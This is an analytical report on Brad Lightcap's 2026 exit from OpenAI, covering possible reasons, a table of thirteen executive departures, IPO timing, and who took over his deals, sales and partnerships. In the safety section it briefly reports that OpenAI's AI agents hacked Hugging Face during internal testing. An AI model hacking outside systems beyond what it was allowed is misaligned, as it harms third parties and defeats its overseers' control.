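Lightcap managed DeployCo in April 2026 and oversaw the hiring of its early engineers, but his part in the financing is harder to establish. Bloomberg reported on March 16 that talks with TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital were advanced, and Reuters described the guaranteed return a week later. Lightcap was still chief operating officer then, so the main terms took shape before he changed jobs. He probably worked on the agreement, since he was responsible for partnerships and Simo praised his dealmaking. But the reports don't name the negotiators, and a promise that could cost billions of dollars would also have needed support from Altman and probably from Friar, the finance chief.

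OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention Lightcap. The Next Web's report on the launch quoted him as saying that customers needed help "going from pilot to production". The quotation does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and the report called him chief operating officer, his old title. The quotation matches what he had said in earlier interviews, but it is weak evidence that he was the public face of the project.

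Lightcap announced his departure exactly three months after the launch, when DeployCo was just starting to find customers. If the investors' five years began in May 2026, OpenAI will not know what the guarantee cost until 2031.

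## Why did he leave?

Lightcap's only stated reason for leaving OpenAI was that he wanted to start something new. In August he said he would share more "soon". As far as public reports show, he had not announced a company or any other project by early December 2026.

That silence doesn't mean the project was an excuse. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science programme, announced his exit on April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Six months later, in October, he launched Warp Sciences with $215 million from investors at a valuation of $865 million, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*. It plans to build an automated American laboratory for drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China. If Lightcap stayed until early September and then took as long as Weil,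 he would present his project in about March 2027.

He also didn't need a finished plan before he resigned. Investors were willing to back people from OpenAI at a very early stage. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wang, a researcher, was in talks in July to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery startup that had no name or product. Lightcap had been an investor and had run OpenAI's finances, so he could probably raise money more easily than most founders.

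Lightcap's explanation is the only one from someone who certainly knows why he left, but it may be incomplete. Executives often say they are leaving to start something when they also have other reasons to leave. Other explanations for his departure are based mostly on what else was happening at OpenAI that summer.

### A smaller job since April

Lightcap may well have left because his new job was too narrow for him. In April 2026 he had given up the COO post and nearly all his staff for special projects, which left him with a list of deals after supervising a sales force of hundreds. Open Magazine came close to this explanation when it treated his exit in August as the end of a transition that began in April.

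Events in July may have made Lightcap's position clearer to him. Fidji Simo, whom Altman had placed above him in 2025, gave up her full-time job after her chronic illness flared up and became a part-time adviser, 王 reported. She had been Altman's deputy for the business side, a job much like the one he had announced for Lightcap in March 2025. But Lightcap stayed in special projects while Brockman took a larger part in the business. If Lightcap had hoped to regain his old authority, this would have discouraged him, though there is no public sign that he had.

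Lightcap could instead have changed roles because he was already thinking of leaving. Simo wrote in April that he had "decided" to make the change, and a narrower job would have let him hand over his departments in good order before he left. His remark that he had spent the past few months on "the next horizon" fits either explanation, because he might have started thinking about life after OpenAI only once he had a lighter job, or he might have asked for the lighter job because he was already thinking about it. Knowing when he first told Altman that he wanted to leave would help, but neither man has given a date.

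Lightcap's smaller job probably made it easier to leave, because he had less to give up and other people were already doing most of his old work. That doesn't mean it was the reason he left, and he did stay through the Deployment Company's launch.

### Thirteen departures in nineteen weeks

Lightcap was one of at least 13 executives and researchers who left OpenAI or gave up senior posts there between April 3 and August 14, 2026. The table combines the lists in Forlini, The Next Web and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* with reports on individual cases. A dash means these sources give no reason.

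| Date in 2026 | Person and post | Reason given | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | Recovery from cancer | Health | Field |
| April 17 | Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science | — (launched Warp Sciences in October) | New venture | Bloomberg Law; Stanciuc |
| April 17 | Bill Peebles, head of the Sora video app | — (OpenAI had just decided to end Sora) | Other | Bloomberg Law |
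| April 17 | Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications | — | Other | The Next Web |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | — | Other | Forlini |
| Early July | Fidji Simo, head of applications and later of AGI deployment | Chronic illness | Health | 王; Forlini |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | — | Safety staff | Forlini |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of AI safety teams | — | Safety staff | Axios |
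| By mid-July | Miles Wang, researcher | To found a drug-discovery startup | New venture | Dina |
| July or August | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment | — | Safety staff | Axios; The Next Web |
| Reported August 10 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | — | Safety staff | Forlini |
| August 11 | Brad Lightcap, head of special projects | To "start something new" | New venture | Forlini |
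| August 14 | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | A change in how OpenAI sells its technology, according to Brockman | Replacement | Axios |

The Next Web counted Lightcap as the ninth senior figure to leave since the spring, although by its own list he was the tenth. Its phrase "near-total turnover" overstates the change in OpenAI's leadership, since Altman, Brockman and finance chief Sarah Friar all stayed.

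These cases differ too much to have a single cause. Rouch and Simo were ill. Peebles ran a product that OpenAI was closing, and Dresser had a named successor on the day her exit became public. Zoph had been back at OpenAI for only five months after working at Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Mira Murati founded.

We can also learn very little from the timing of other exits. There were thirteen departures in 19 weeks, or about one every ten days, so almost anyone who left that summer would have left around the same time as someone else. The Financial Times reported Bakalar's exit the day before Lightcap announced his, and Dresser's followed three days later. Neither date is evidence about Lightcap's motives. Establishing those would require something more direct, such as an internal message or an account from a person who took part in the decision.

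### Did Brockman push him out?

Axios gave something closer to an inside account. In the week that Lightcap's and Dresser's exits became public, it described the departures as part of an effort to retool the leadership before the IPO. It wrote that strategy explained the changes better than the usual movement of AI staff between companies.

A source familiar with the matter said Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would take OpenAI past Anthropic in enterprise adoption. The source called him "a founder in founder mode", Silicon Valley's term for a founder who gets involved in the details instead of leaving them to managers. Brockman was meeting more customers and teams than ever. In July, he had told reporters that his focus had moved from computing power and models the year before to what he called the "compute-powered economy".

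Another source told Axios that the departures were viewed as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership".

The only published evidence that OpenAI may have wanted Lightcap to go is a remark from an anonymous source, paraphrased by Axios. This evidence is weak. The paraphrase doesn't specify who held this view, and it covers a whole group of people rather than Lightcap specifically. It can't be right about everyone in that group, because Simo left for health reasons. It also makes little sense for the safety and ethics staff, who were not responsible for beating Anthropic to business customers.

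The description fits Dresser much better. She ran sales, left after less than a year, and Brockman himself announced her replacement. Lightcap hadn't run sales since April, so removing him in August would not have improved sales, except perhaps by ending his influence on Altman.

The order of events also fits this theory poorly. Lightcap lost most of his power in the April reshuffle, which Simo announced while she still ran the business side and before Brockman took on his larger role. Brockman might have wanted Lightcap out by August, but he would have needed Altman's support, since Lightcap reported to Altman.

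Anthropic caught up with OpenAI among business customers while Lightcap was COO, so a critic could still argue that he underperformed. But in July Altman wrote that OpenAI had not had its best 12 months and that this was "mostly my fault", according to Calcalistech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

Altman's friendly reply to the resignation and Lightcap's offer to stay for a few weeks are only weak evidence against a dismissal, because companies often arrange polite exits for executives they want to lose, especially before an IPO. The timing of the Deployment Company's launch is also ambiguous. OpenAI might have been content to see him go after the launch, or he might have waited for it so that he could leave with the main deal finished.

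OpenAI may have encouraged him to leave, but an anonymous comment about a dozen people is not enough evidence to conclude that it did.

### The $7 billion tender offer

On August 10, the day before Lightcap's announcement, OpenAI completed a tender offer in which current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares. Calcalistech, citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI bought the shares itself, whereas investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares in earlier sales. In June, Altman had told staff that the price would be $687.69 a share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. At that price, $7 billion buys about 10.2 million shares, or roughly 0.8 percent of a company valued at $852 billion.

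Cash from such a sale can let someone afford to quit. Forlini suggested this might apply to Lightcap, writing that it was "possible, if not probable" that he had made a large profit. Two former employees told her that many people, including some outside the leadership, had made around $10 million from the buyouts. She presumed that Lightcap's payout was much larger.

This is conjecture. No public information shows how many shares Lightcap owned or whether he sold any. A long-serving executive would normally have more shares than an ordinary employee, but the rules of a sale can limit how much each person may sell.

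Earlier sales had such limits. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million each to SoftBank at $210 a share, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024). A larger sale in October 2025 came to $6.6 billion. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026), published by a company that runs a market in private shares, reports that more than 600 people took part and about 75 of them reached a cap of $30 million. The average was therefore at most $11 million per seller, close to what Forlini's sources described. If the same cap applied in August 2026, Lightcap could have received up to $30 million, but that too is a guess.

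These earlier sales make it less likely that money explains his exit. After seven years at OpenAI, Lightcap could probably have sold enough shares in 2025 to live on for the rest of his life. The 2026 sale may have made him richer, but he probably could have left without it.

The sale might explain when Lightcap left better than why. Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned it as early as March, during its $122 billion funding round. (The same article dates both earlier sales to 2024, but the $6.6 billion one closed in October 2025.) Lightcap was still COO in March, so he very likely knew about the plan before he changed jobs. He could have decided to leave months earlier and waited until the sale was over.

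He may not have had to wait, however, because former employees could also take part in the August sale. Fortune (2025) reported that anyone who had worked at OpenAI for at least two years could sell in the 2025 sale. If the 2026 rules were similar, Lightcap could have resigned in June and still sold his shares.

OpenAI may also have waited to announce his departure until the share sale had closed, because the news that a long-serving executive was leaving might have affected whether employees sold their shares or kept them. This is also speculation, but it would explain the one-day gap as well as his own financial interest would.

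### A disagreement over safety or strategy?

Lightcap left at a difficult time for OpenAI's safety work. During internal testing, its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI confirmed this a few weeks after Heidecke, its head of safety, left. Axios, citing Wired, described a "messy reorganization" of the teams responsible for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Four of the 13 people in the table worked on safety or ethics.

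Semafor listed Lightcap's exit alongside those of safety staff, and a Korean report, *상장 앞두고 또 떠났다"⋯오픈AI 고위 임원 '줄퇴사', IPO 영향 촉각* (설, 2026), noted that it came one day after the news about Bakalar. Neither claimed that he had left over safety, but a reader could easily get that impression, particularly as Lightcap had written about things "the world will need to get right".

People who resign over safety often make their reasons clear. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote publicly that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Lightcap, by contrast, wrote that he believed in OpenAI more than ever and that success felt close.

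Lightcap worked on the business side, and he has not criticised OpenAI's handling of safety in any public statement about his exit. His letter doesn't rule out private doubts, because a departing executive with shares in the company has good reasons to be polite. He might also have wanted to work on safety without having quarrelled with anyone. The problems he left unnamed could include safety, energy, jobs or regulation.

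A dispute over strategy is easier to imagine, because OpenAI's leaders did have one. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman and Friar disagreed about when to go public, and that the company had missed internal revenue targets. Lightcap had once held Friar's job and was working on large investments, so he presumably had an opinion about the IPO, but the account of the disagreement doesn't mention him.

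OpenAI also cut back its projects in 2026, ending Sora and others. Lightcap had welcomed a narrower focus at the end of 2025, when he called Altman's "code red" refreshing. He was publicly defending his boss, but the remark doesn't suggest that he opposed the change.

A disagreement is the explanation with the least evidence. It remains possible only because outsiders rarely learn what executives argue about.

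### Leaving before an IPO

Lightcap's exit attracted more attention because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Before a company lists in the United States, it publishes a prospectus that describes its finances, its risks and the people who run it. Investors who can't judge the technology may rely heavily on those people. When several leave shortly before the listing, investors may worry that the company is losing people it needs, or that insiders have seen bad news coming. One report described growing concern about OpenAI's value and the stability of its management.

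A company can also have good reason to change executives at this stage, because replacing a sales chief before the prospectus comes out is less disruptive than doing so a few months after the listing. Executives who don't want to spend several years at a public company have a similar reason to leave early.

The Next Web found Lightcap's timing odd because executives who own part of a company that is about to go public rarely leave unless something prompts them. But employees usually earn their shares gradually, and when they leave, they keep the shares they have already earned, or "vested", and lose only the rest.

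Suppose an executive has 100,000 shares, of which 75,000 have vested. At the tender price, the vested shares are worth about $51.6 million and the other 25,000 about $17.2 million. An executive who resigns forfeits the unvested shares. If OpenAI then lists at $1 trillion without issuing new shares, the price rises to about $807 and the vested shares are worth $60.5 million, so the executive still gains almost $9 million.

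Lightcap's own terms aren't public. The shares he received when he joined eight years earlier had probably vested long before he left, but some of his later awards may not have. He also gave up any new awards and the chance to help lead the company at its listing, though he had already lost much of that role in April.

The listing was also less imminent than the phrase "pre-IPO" suggests. OpenAI announced its confidential filing on June 8 and warned that the offering "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Bloomberg reported that it could still happen in the autumn. Later in June, Altman told employees that he expected it "within the next year" and had filed to keep the option of going sooner.

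The press reported several reasons for the IPO delay. Altman reportedly wanted a valuation of at least $1 trillion, while advisers worried about volatile technology stocks and the weak performance of SpaceX shares after its IPO. OpenAI was also losing a lot of money and ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to list eventually. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon had agreed to invest depended on an IPO or a technological milestone.

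When Lightcap resigned in August, OpenAI still had no date for its IPO. On September 11, Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview with Fortune, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". According to Estrada, this was the first on-the-record confirmation.

By December, OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had expected. EconoTimes gave no source for these figures. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* put the amount raised so far at about $11 billion. Anthropic had already gone public by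 then.

Lightcap therefore did not leave just before a listing. OpenAI's staff had known since June that they might have to wait another year, which is a long time for someone who wants to start something else. If he kept his vested shares, he can still profit when OpenAI lists. If he sold some in August, he received roughly a third less per share than OpenAI was asking new investors to pay in December. This estimate ignores any new shares issued since.

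## Who does his work now, and what did OpenAI lose?

According to Ticong, OpenAI told Reuters after Lightcap resigned that he had already moved away from the day-to-day management of its larger organisations and that it did not expect his exit to affect its teams. But Forlini, writing in Fortune, ranked his departure as the most significant of the year.

OpenAI was describing how its teams would run from August onwards, while Forlini mostly cited Lightcap's long tenure and the departments he had set up. Both could be right, because a company can lose someone who built much of it without much disruption if he has already handed over his work.

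Each judgment has a weakness. OpenAI wanted to reassure customers and future shareholders. Its statement was also about teams, while Lightcap's whole job since April had been complex deals and investments. Forlini's judgment came two days before OpenAI announced that its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, was leaving too. By August 24, Forlini was calling the change of revenue chief "arguably" the most important of five recent shake-ups among OpenAI's top executives.

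The table lists work that Lightcap did or supervised at some point, and who led it on three dates. "Not confirmed" means that published reports don't make clear who held the post, not that it was empty.

| Work | Before April 3, 2026 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | Lightcap, as COO | No COO; mainly Brockman and Dresser | No COO named |
| Finance | Sarah Friar | Friar | Friar (no change reported) |
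| Legal | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Human resources | Not confirmed (Julia Villagra in March 2025) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Enterprise sales | Dresser, under Lightcap | Dresser, then Dali Rajic from August 24 | Rajic, with Brian McCarthy |
| Consulting firms and resellers | Lightcap had overall charge | Colleen Kapase | Kapase (no change reported) |
| Largest partners, such as Microsoft | Lightcap | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
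| Government work | Lightcap | Jason Kwon | Kwon (no change reported) |
| Data centres and computing power | Brockman, with Sachin Katti running Stargate from March | Katti | Uday Ruddarraju |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | In planning while Lightcap was COO | Lightcap | No successor named |
| OpenAI Startup Fund | Ian Hathaway, with Lightcap overseeing it | Hathaway; Lightcap's role not confirmed | Not confirmed |
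| Complex deals and investments | Lightcap | Lightcap | No successor named |

When Lightcap left in August, OpenAI lost his work on the Deployment Company, on complex deals and possibly on the Startup Fund. He had already given up everything else on the list in April or earlier.

### The departments he had already left

Friar had been finance chief for about two years when Lightcap resigned. In late August she told staff that OpenAI would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. She was therefore still in charge of the finance department he had started and of the IPO preparations.

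The heads of legal and human resources are harder to identify. Altman presented Villagra as chief people officer in March 2025, but that does not show who had the job in 2026. Hinchliffe (2026) wrote in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that almost all of a group of senior women OpenAI had recruited two years earlier had left. Neither department was part of special projects in August, so Lightcap's resignation did not leave either without a leader.

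### Brockman instead of a chief operating officer

OpenAI had not publicly named a new COO by early December 2026, eight months after Lightcap gave up the title. Brockman had taken over much of the job but did not have the title.

OpenAI did not plan to replace Fidji Simo either when she stepped down in July, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). In a memo to staff, Simo divided her duties between Brockman, Friar and Kwon. Brockman kept the product business, which he had run since her medical leave began in April, and CNBC called him the company's "new second-in-command". He also took over the revenue organisation that month, Forlini reported. So when Lightcap resigned, Brockman was already running products and sales, a remit at least as large as the one Altman had given Lightcap in March 2025.

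Brockman's responsibilities kept growing in the autumn. OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer, and she reports to him, according to Constantin's *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (2026).

OpenAI has probably decided to do without a COO for now, since it gave the work to Brockman instead of appointing a temporary COO. But it might still want one and have failed to find one, as seems to have happened for a while with the communications job. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, reported that the job had been vacant for 10 months and that Hazelbaker had turned it down in the spring before accepting it.

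### From Dresser to Rajic

Sales changed hands more than any other part of Lightcap's old job. Dresser had run the sales organisation under him since December 2025 and kept it when he moved to special projects. OpenAI announced on August 13, two days after his resignation, that she would leave after a transition period and that Dali Rajic would replace her. (Several outlets reported this on August 14.)

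Axios reported that Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave" to pursue other opportunities. But Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, cited Forlini's sources, who suggested that OpenAI had decided to let her go. The second account fits the timing better, because OpenAI had a successor ready on the day it announced her exit and so must have started recruiting well before then. But Dresser may have told Brockman privately weeks earlier that she wanted to leave.

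Josh Kushner, one of OpenAI's investors, introduced Rajic to the company, and Brockman decided to hire him. Rajic had helped build the sales organisation of AppDynamics, a software company that Cisco bought for $3.7 billion in 2017. He later worked at the security companies Zscaler and Wiz. A source with ties to Anthropic told Forlini that recruiting him was a "coup". He started at OpenAI on August 24.

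Rajic follows a sales method called MEDDPICC, whose letters stand for eight things a salesperson should know about a possible deal. At the 5,000-employee insurance company from the earlier examples, the salesperson would have to find out:

- which figures the insurer wants to improve (metrics)
- who controls the budget (economic buyer)
- how the insurer will judge the product (decision criteria)
- who has to approve it and in what order (decision process)
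- what contracts and legal checks it needs (paper process)
- which problem is costing it the most (identify pain)
- which employee will argue for the purchase (champion)
- which other suppliers it is considering (competition)

A manager can then see which deals have gaps and forecast revenue more accurately. Rajic's former colleagues said he also judges new salespeople within a few months by counting their first meetings and product demonstrations, and quickly removes those who fall short. Forlini's source thought investors would look for this kind of predictable revenue before an IPO.

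The department Lightcap supervised in early 2024 was very different. Salespeople had no quotas and earned no commission. Dresser began to change that before Lightcap resigned, and a former employee told Forlini that Dresser had pushed for reliable, detailed reporting. Rajic is continuing the change, which would probably have continued even if Lightcap had stayed in special projects.

OpenAI's announcement also included a partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners, which The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* described as a firm that recruits sales leaders. The article presented the partnership as a sign that OpenAI was rebuilding its whole sales operation.

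The first major recruit, Brian McCarthy, came on September 17. *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he had worked for Rajic at AppDynamics and would help him expand the sales team, including abroad. McCarthy had joined SpaceX only in August, when it bought the coding company Cursor, where he ran sales. OpenAI created the post for him, so he did not replace Lightcap. Rajic also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake, according to a source familiar with the hires.

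At least one sales leader was leaving. Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas, was returning after five months to Salesforce, where she had worked with Dresser. Forlini linked Voss's departure to Dresser's, so it is weak evidence that Lightcap's resignation unsettled the sales team.

OpenAI's claim that Lightcap's exit would not affect its teams therefore looks right for sales. The sales teams were changing a great deal, but most of that change followed Dresser's departure and Brockman's plans for the business.

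### The partner programme

Lightcap used to be responsible for all of OpenAI's partnerships, including those with consulting firms and Microsoft. OpenAI has since given part of this work to specialists. Colleen Kapase, who came from Google Cloud, is vice-president of strategic global partnerships and ecosystems. Philip Larson joined later to run the OpenAI Partner Network, the programme for companies that sell and install OpenAI's products.

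OpenAI formally launched the programme in June 2026 with a $150 million investment. According to Ticong, consulting firms, systems integrators, technology providers and data companies can join. They start at the Select tier and can move up to Advanced and Elite by selling more, showing technical skill and completing more installations. Qualified partners can also sell jointly with OpenAI's staff.

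For example, a consulting firm that already works for an insurer could suggest ChatGPT Enterprise, bring in an OpenAI salesperson and then charge the insurer for installing it. OpenAI gets an introduction from a firm the insurer trusts and needs fewer engineers of its own. A trial scheme called Forward Deployed Experts gives some partners' staff closer contact with OpenAI's technical teams during difficult projects.

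OpenAI planned to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. Starting in June, it would have to certify more than 40,000 a month. If it spent all $150 million on training, that would be $500 per consultant, so the certificate probably requires a fairly short course. OpenAI could reach the target and still have too few people who can rebuild an insurer's claims system.

The programme was also new to some of the companies it was meant for. In June Ethan Simmons, chief executive of the technology services firm PTP, said his company followed OpenAI's models but had not yet really considered OpenAI as a reselling partner. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) quoted him as expecting more customers to buy the models through Amazon's online marketplace.

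Ticong, writing for companies like these, saw no reason for them to change their plans when Lightcap left, but advised them to watch whether Kapase and Larson kept their jobs. The advice is sensible because they now handle the contacts, training and support that partners depend on. In the same week, OpenAI and IBM agreed to jointly sell industry-specific AI products, Fortune reported.

Even after Kapase's appointment, it is unclear who manages OpenAI's largest partnerships. In 2025, Lightcap was responsible for those with Microsoft and Apple, whose agreements with OpenAI are far more complicated than a reseller's. Dresser took on most of his responsibilities in April, but OpenAI has not said whether these two partnerships were among them, or who took them over when she left. Altman had negotiated with Microsoft's leaders himself for years, so he may have kept that relationship.

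### Who took over the data centres?

Altman also gave Lightcap responsibility for infrastructure in March 2025, but Brockman was overseeing the data centres by that August. What happened to the data centres in 2026 is therefore mostly unrelated to Lightcap's exit.

Chris Malone, the head of data centres, left in August 2026 after 17 months. He had reported to Brockman until OpenAI moved him under Sachin Katti, a vice-president who had joined from Intel in late 2025. TechRadar said three executives shared Malone's old work, along with an unnamed technology chief for computing power. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the unnamed chief was one of those three, Uday Ruddarraju. By then Ruddarraju was taking over the whole operation from Katti.

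Ruddarraju had run infrastructure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He praised Katti for "maintaining the commercial partnerships" and said he would now have to spend more time on them himself. The partnerships include agreements for other companies to build, finance and lease data centres for OpenAI. Katti was managing these agreements while Lightcap was still head of special projects, though they would have suited that job.

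OpenAI also appears able to make very large deals without relying on Lightcap alone. On August 17, six days after he resigned, Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion in payments for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, if OpenAI cannot pay. The limit is about 26 times the $4 billion that investors put into the Deployment Company. Katti oversaw the Ohio project for OpenAI, according to Constantin.

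But Lightcap had promised to stay for a few weeks, so he was probably still at OpenAI when Nvidia signed. Negotiations on that scale take months, and he might have worked on the financing without public credit. The deal is good evidence that other executives could lead a large project, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI would manage without him.

### The work without a named successor

Lightcap's clearest piece of unfinished work is the Deployment Company, which was only starting to find customers when he resigned. 설 credited him with leading its launch as head of special projects, a stronger claim than OpenAI has made publicly.

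OpenAI has not announced who will supervise the venture in Lightcap's place. Arnaud Fournier, the venture's technology chief, previously led OpenAI's own forward-deployed engineers, so the engineering should not depend on Lightcap. His departure is more likely to hurt the business side. Someone has to get the private equity investors to introduce the venture to their companies, integrate the engineers from the firms it agreed to buy, and make enough money that OpenAI doesn't have to pay much under its guarantee. Rajic could take over the work with investors, because his sales team will want the same customers. Friar would have to keep track of the guarantee in any case.

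The Startup Fund is a smaller problem. Hathaway already has legal control, so the fund should continue without an OpenAI executive above him. Investors might still want to know whom to call at OpenAI, particularly when one of the fund's startups competes with an OpenAI product.

OpenAI may not need a single successor to handle complex deals. Simo called Lightcap "our go-to" for them in April, which suggests that other executives brought him their most difficult agreements. OpenAI could now leave each deal to the executive responsible for that part of the company: Friar for fundraising, Ruddarraju for data centres and Kapase for resellers. This should work well for ordinary agreements, but it would be harder when one partner is an investor, a supplier and a customer at once, because the three executives could negotiate separately and make conflicting promises.

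OpenAI did not say that it would replace Lightcap. By December he had been gone for less than four months, whereas the company took ten months to fill the communications job.

### Eight years of knowledge

Lightcap probably remembered more about how OpenAI negotiated its deals with investors than almost anyone else at the company. He joined before Microsoft's first investment and was finance chief or COO during all the later ones. Lawyers can still look up what OpenAI owes Microsoft or what it promised the Deployment Company's investors, but they will find it harder to learn which terms the other side cared about most, what OpenAI offered and then withdrew, or why an odd clause is there.

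His value here is easy to exaggerate. The court records mostly show Altman negotiating with Microsoft, and OpenAI has since replaced some of the old agreements, including the profit caps, so knowledge of the 2019 terms matters much less. Friar has run the company's finances since 2024 and would know the most recent funding rounds at least as well as he did.

OpenAI can still consult Lightcap, though his farewell letter did not mention a formal role. Simo and Katti stayed on as advisers when they gave up their posts, but no similar arrangement for Lightcap has become public. If his new project buys from OpenAI or raises money from it, he will have interests of his own in any conversation about OpenAI's contracts.

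OpenAI would lose more if Lightcap took his knowledge to a rival. Forlini thought it would be "a major shock" if Lightcap joined a competing AI laboratory, and nothing in his letter suggests he will.

His relationships with partners are hard to measure for similar reasons. A private equity firm may find it easier to work with someone it has dealt with for months than with a stranger. But TPG and the other investors chose OpenAI for its technology, its name and a guaranteed return, and they signed contracts with the company, so they are unlikely to leave because one executive did. His departure is more likely to lead to slower decisions or tougher bargaining the next time the two sides renegotiate, and outsiders would rarely hear about either.

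Altman's trust may be the hardest of these things to replace. Altman wrote in OpenAI's March 2025 announcement that it had been clear to him nine years earlier that "Brad was exceptional". Someone Altman trusts that much can make a commitment in a negotiation, fairly confident that Altman will support it. He can also tell Altman that a deal is a bad idea, though it is unknown whether Lightcap often did.

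Most of the people who now do Lightcap's old work joined OpenAI much more recently than he did. In early December, Rajic had been there for just over three months, McCarthy for less than three, Ruddarraju for about 17 months and Friar for about two years. The important exception is Brockman, who left and returned with Altman in November 2023, so OpenAI still has a senior executive whom Altman trusts. But Brockman is now responsible for products, sales and much else, while Lightcap handled only deals and investments and could give more time to a single negotiation.

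### Results since August

In mid-September, after Lightcap had left, OpenAI's latest Astra model overtook Anthropic's Fable in spending by businesses, according to Ramp data that Forlini cited. Anthropic led in Ramp's earlier figures, but those counted paying customers, while the new ones compare spending on a single model from each company.

The overall revenue figures are less impressive. Friar said in mid-August that revenue was running at $40 billion a year, or about $3.33 billion a month. Dina later reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which works out to the same monthly average. If Friar's figure was based on July, revenue in August and September was close to its July level, after jumping 20 percent in July.

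Rounding could hide some growth. A quarterly total of $10.4 billion would still round to $10 billion, and it would leave about $7.07 billion for August and September, or $3.53 billion a month, which is 6 percent above July. Even so, growth seems to have slowed sharply just as Lightcap and Dresser were leaving.

It would be a mistake to blame him for this or to credit his successors with Astra's success. He had not run sales since April. OpenAI had also cut prices, and Friar said customers were watching their spending on AI more closely. July may have been an unusually good month. A new model, a new revenue chief and Lightcap's exit all came within a few weeks, and we can't know how OpenAI would have done if he had stayed.

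Large sales are also slow. Maggie Hott's team took four to six months on average to close one, and at that pace a sale that began on Rajic's first day would close between late December 2026 and late February 2027. Talks for many of the contracts OpenAI signed in the autumn must have started under Dresser, and a few of the longest may go back to Lightcap's time as COO.

By December, OpenAI's private fundraising had fallen short of the company's hopes. That fundraising is closer to the work Lightcap was doing when he left. A skilled dealmaker might have helped, but investors were also reacting to the delayed IPO, OpenAI's losses and its safety incidents. Friar and Altman would have led those talks even if Lightcap had stayed.

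The Deployment Company could provide more specific evidence, because it is the one large project he managed until he resigned. If its investors said that introductions to customers had stopped after August, or that nobody at OpenAI could resolve their questions, his absence would be a plausible cause. Slow growth alone would be much weaker evidence, since the company had hardly any customers to lose when he left.
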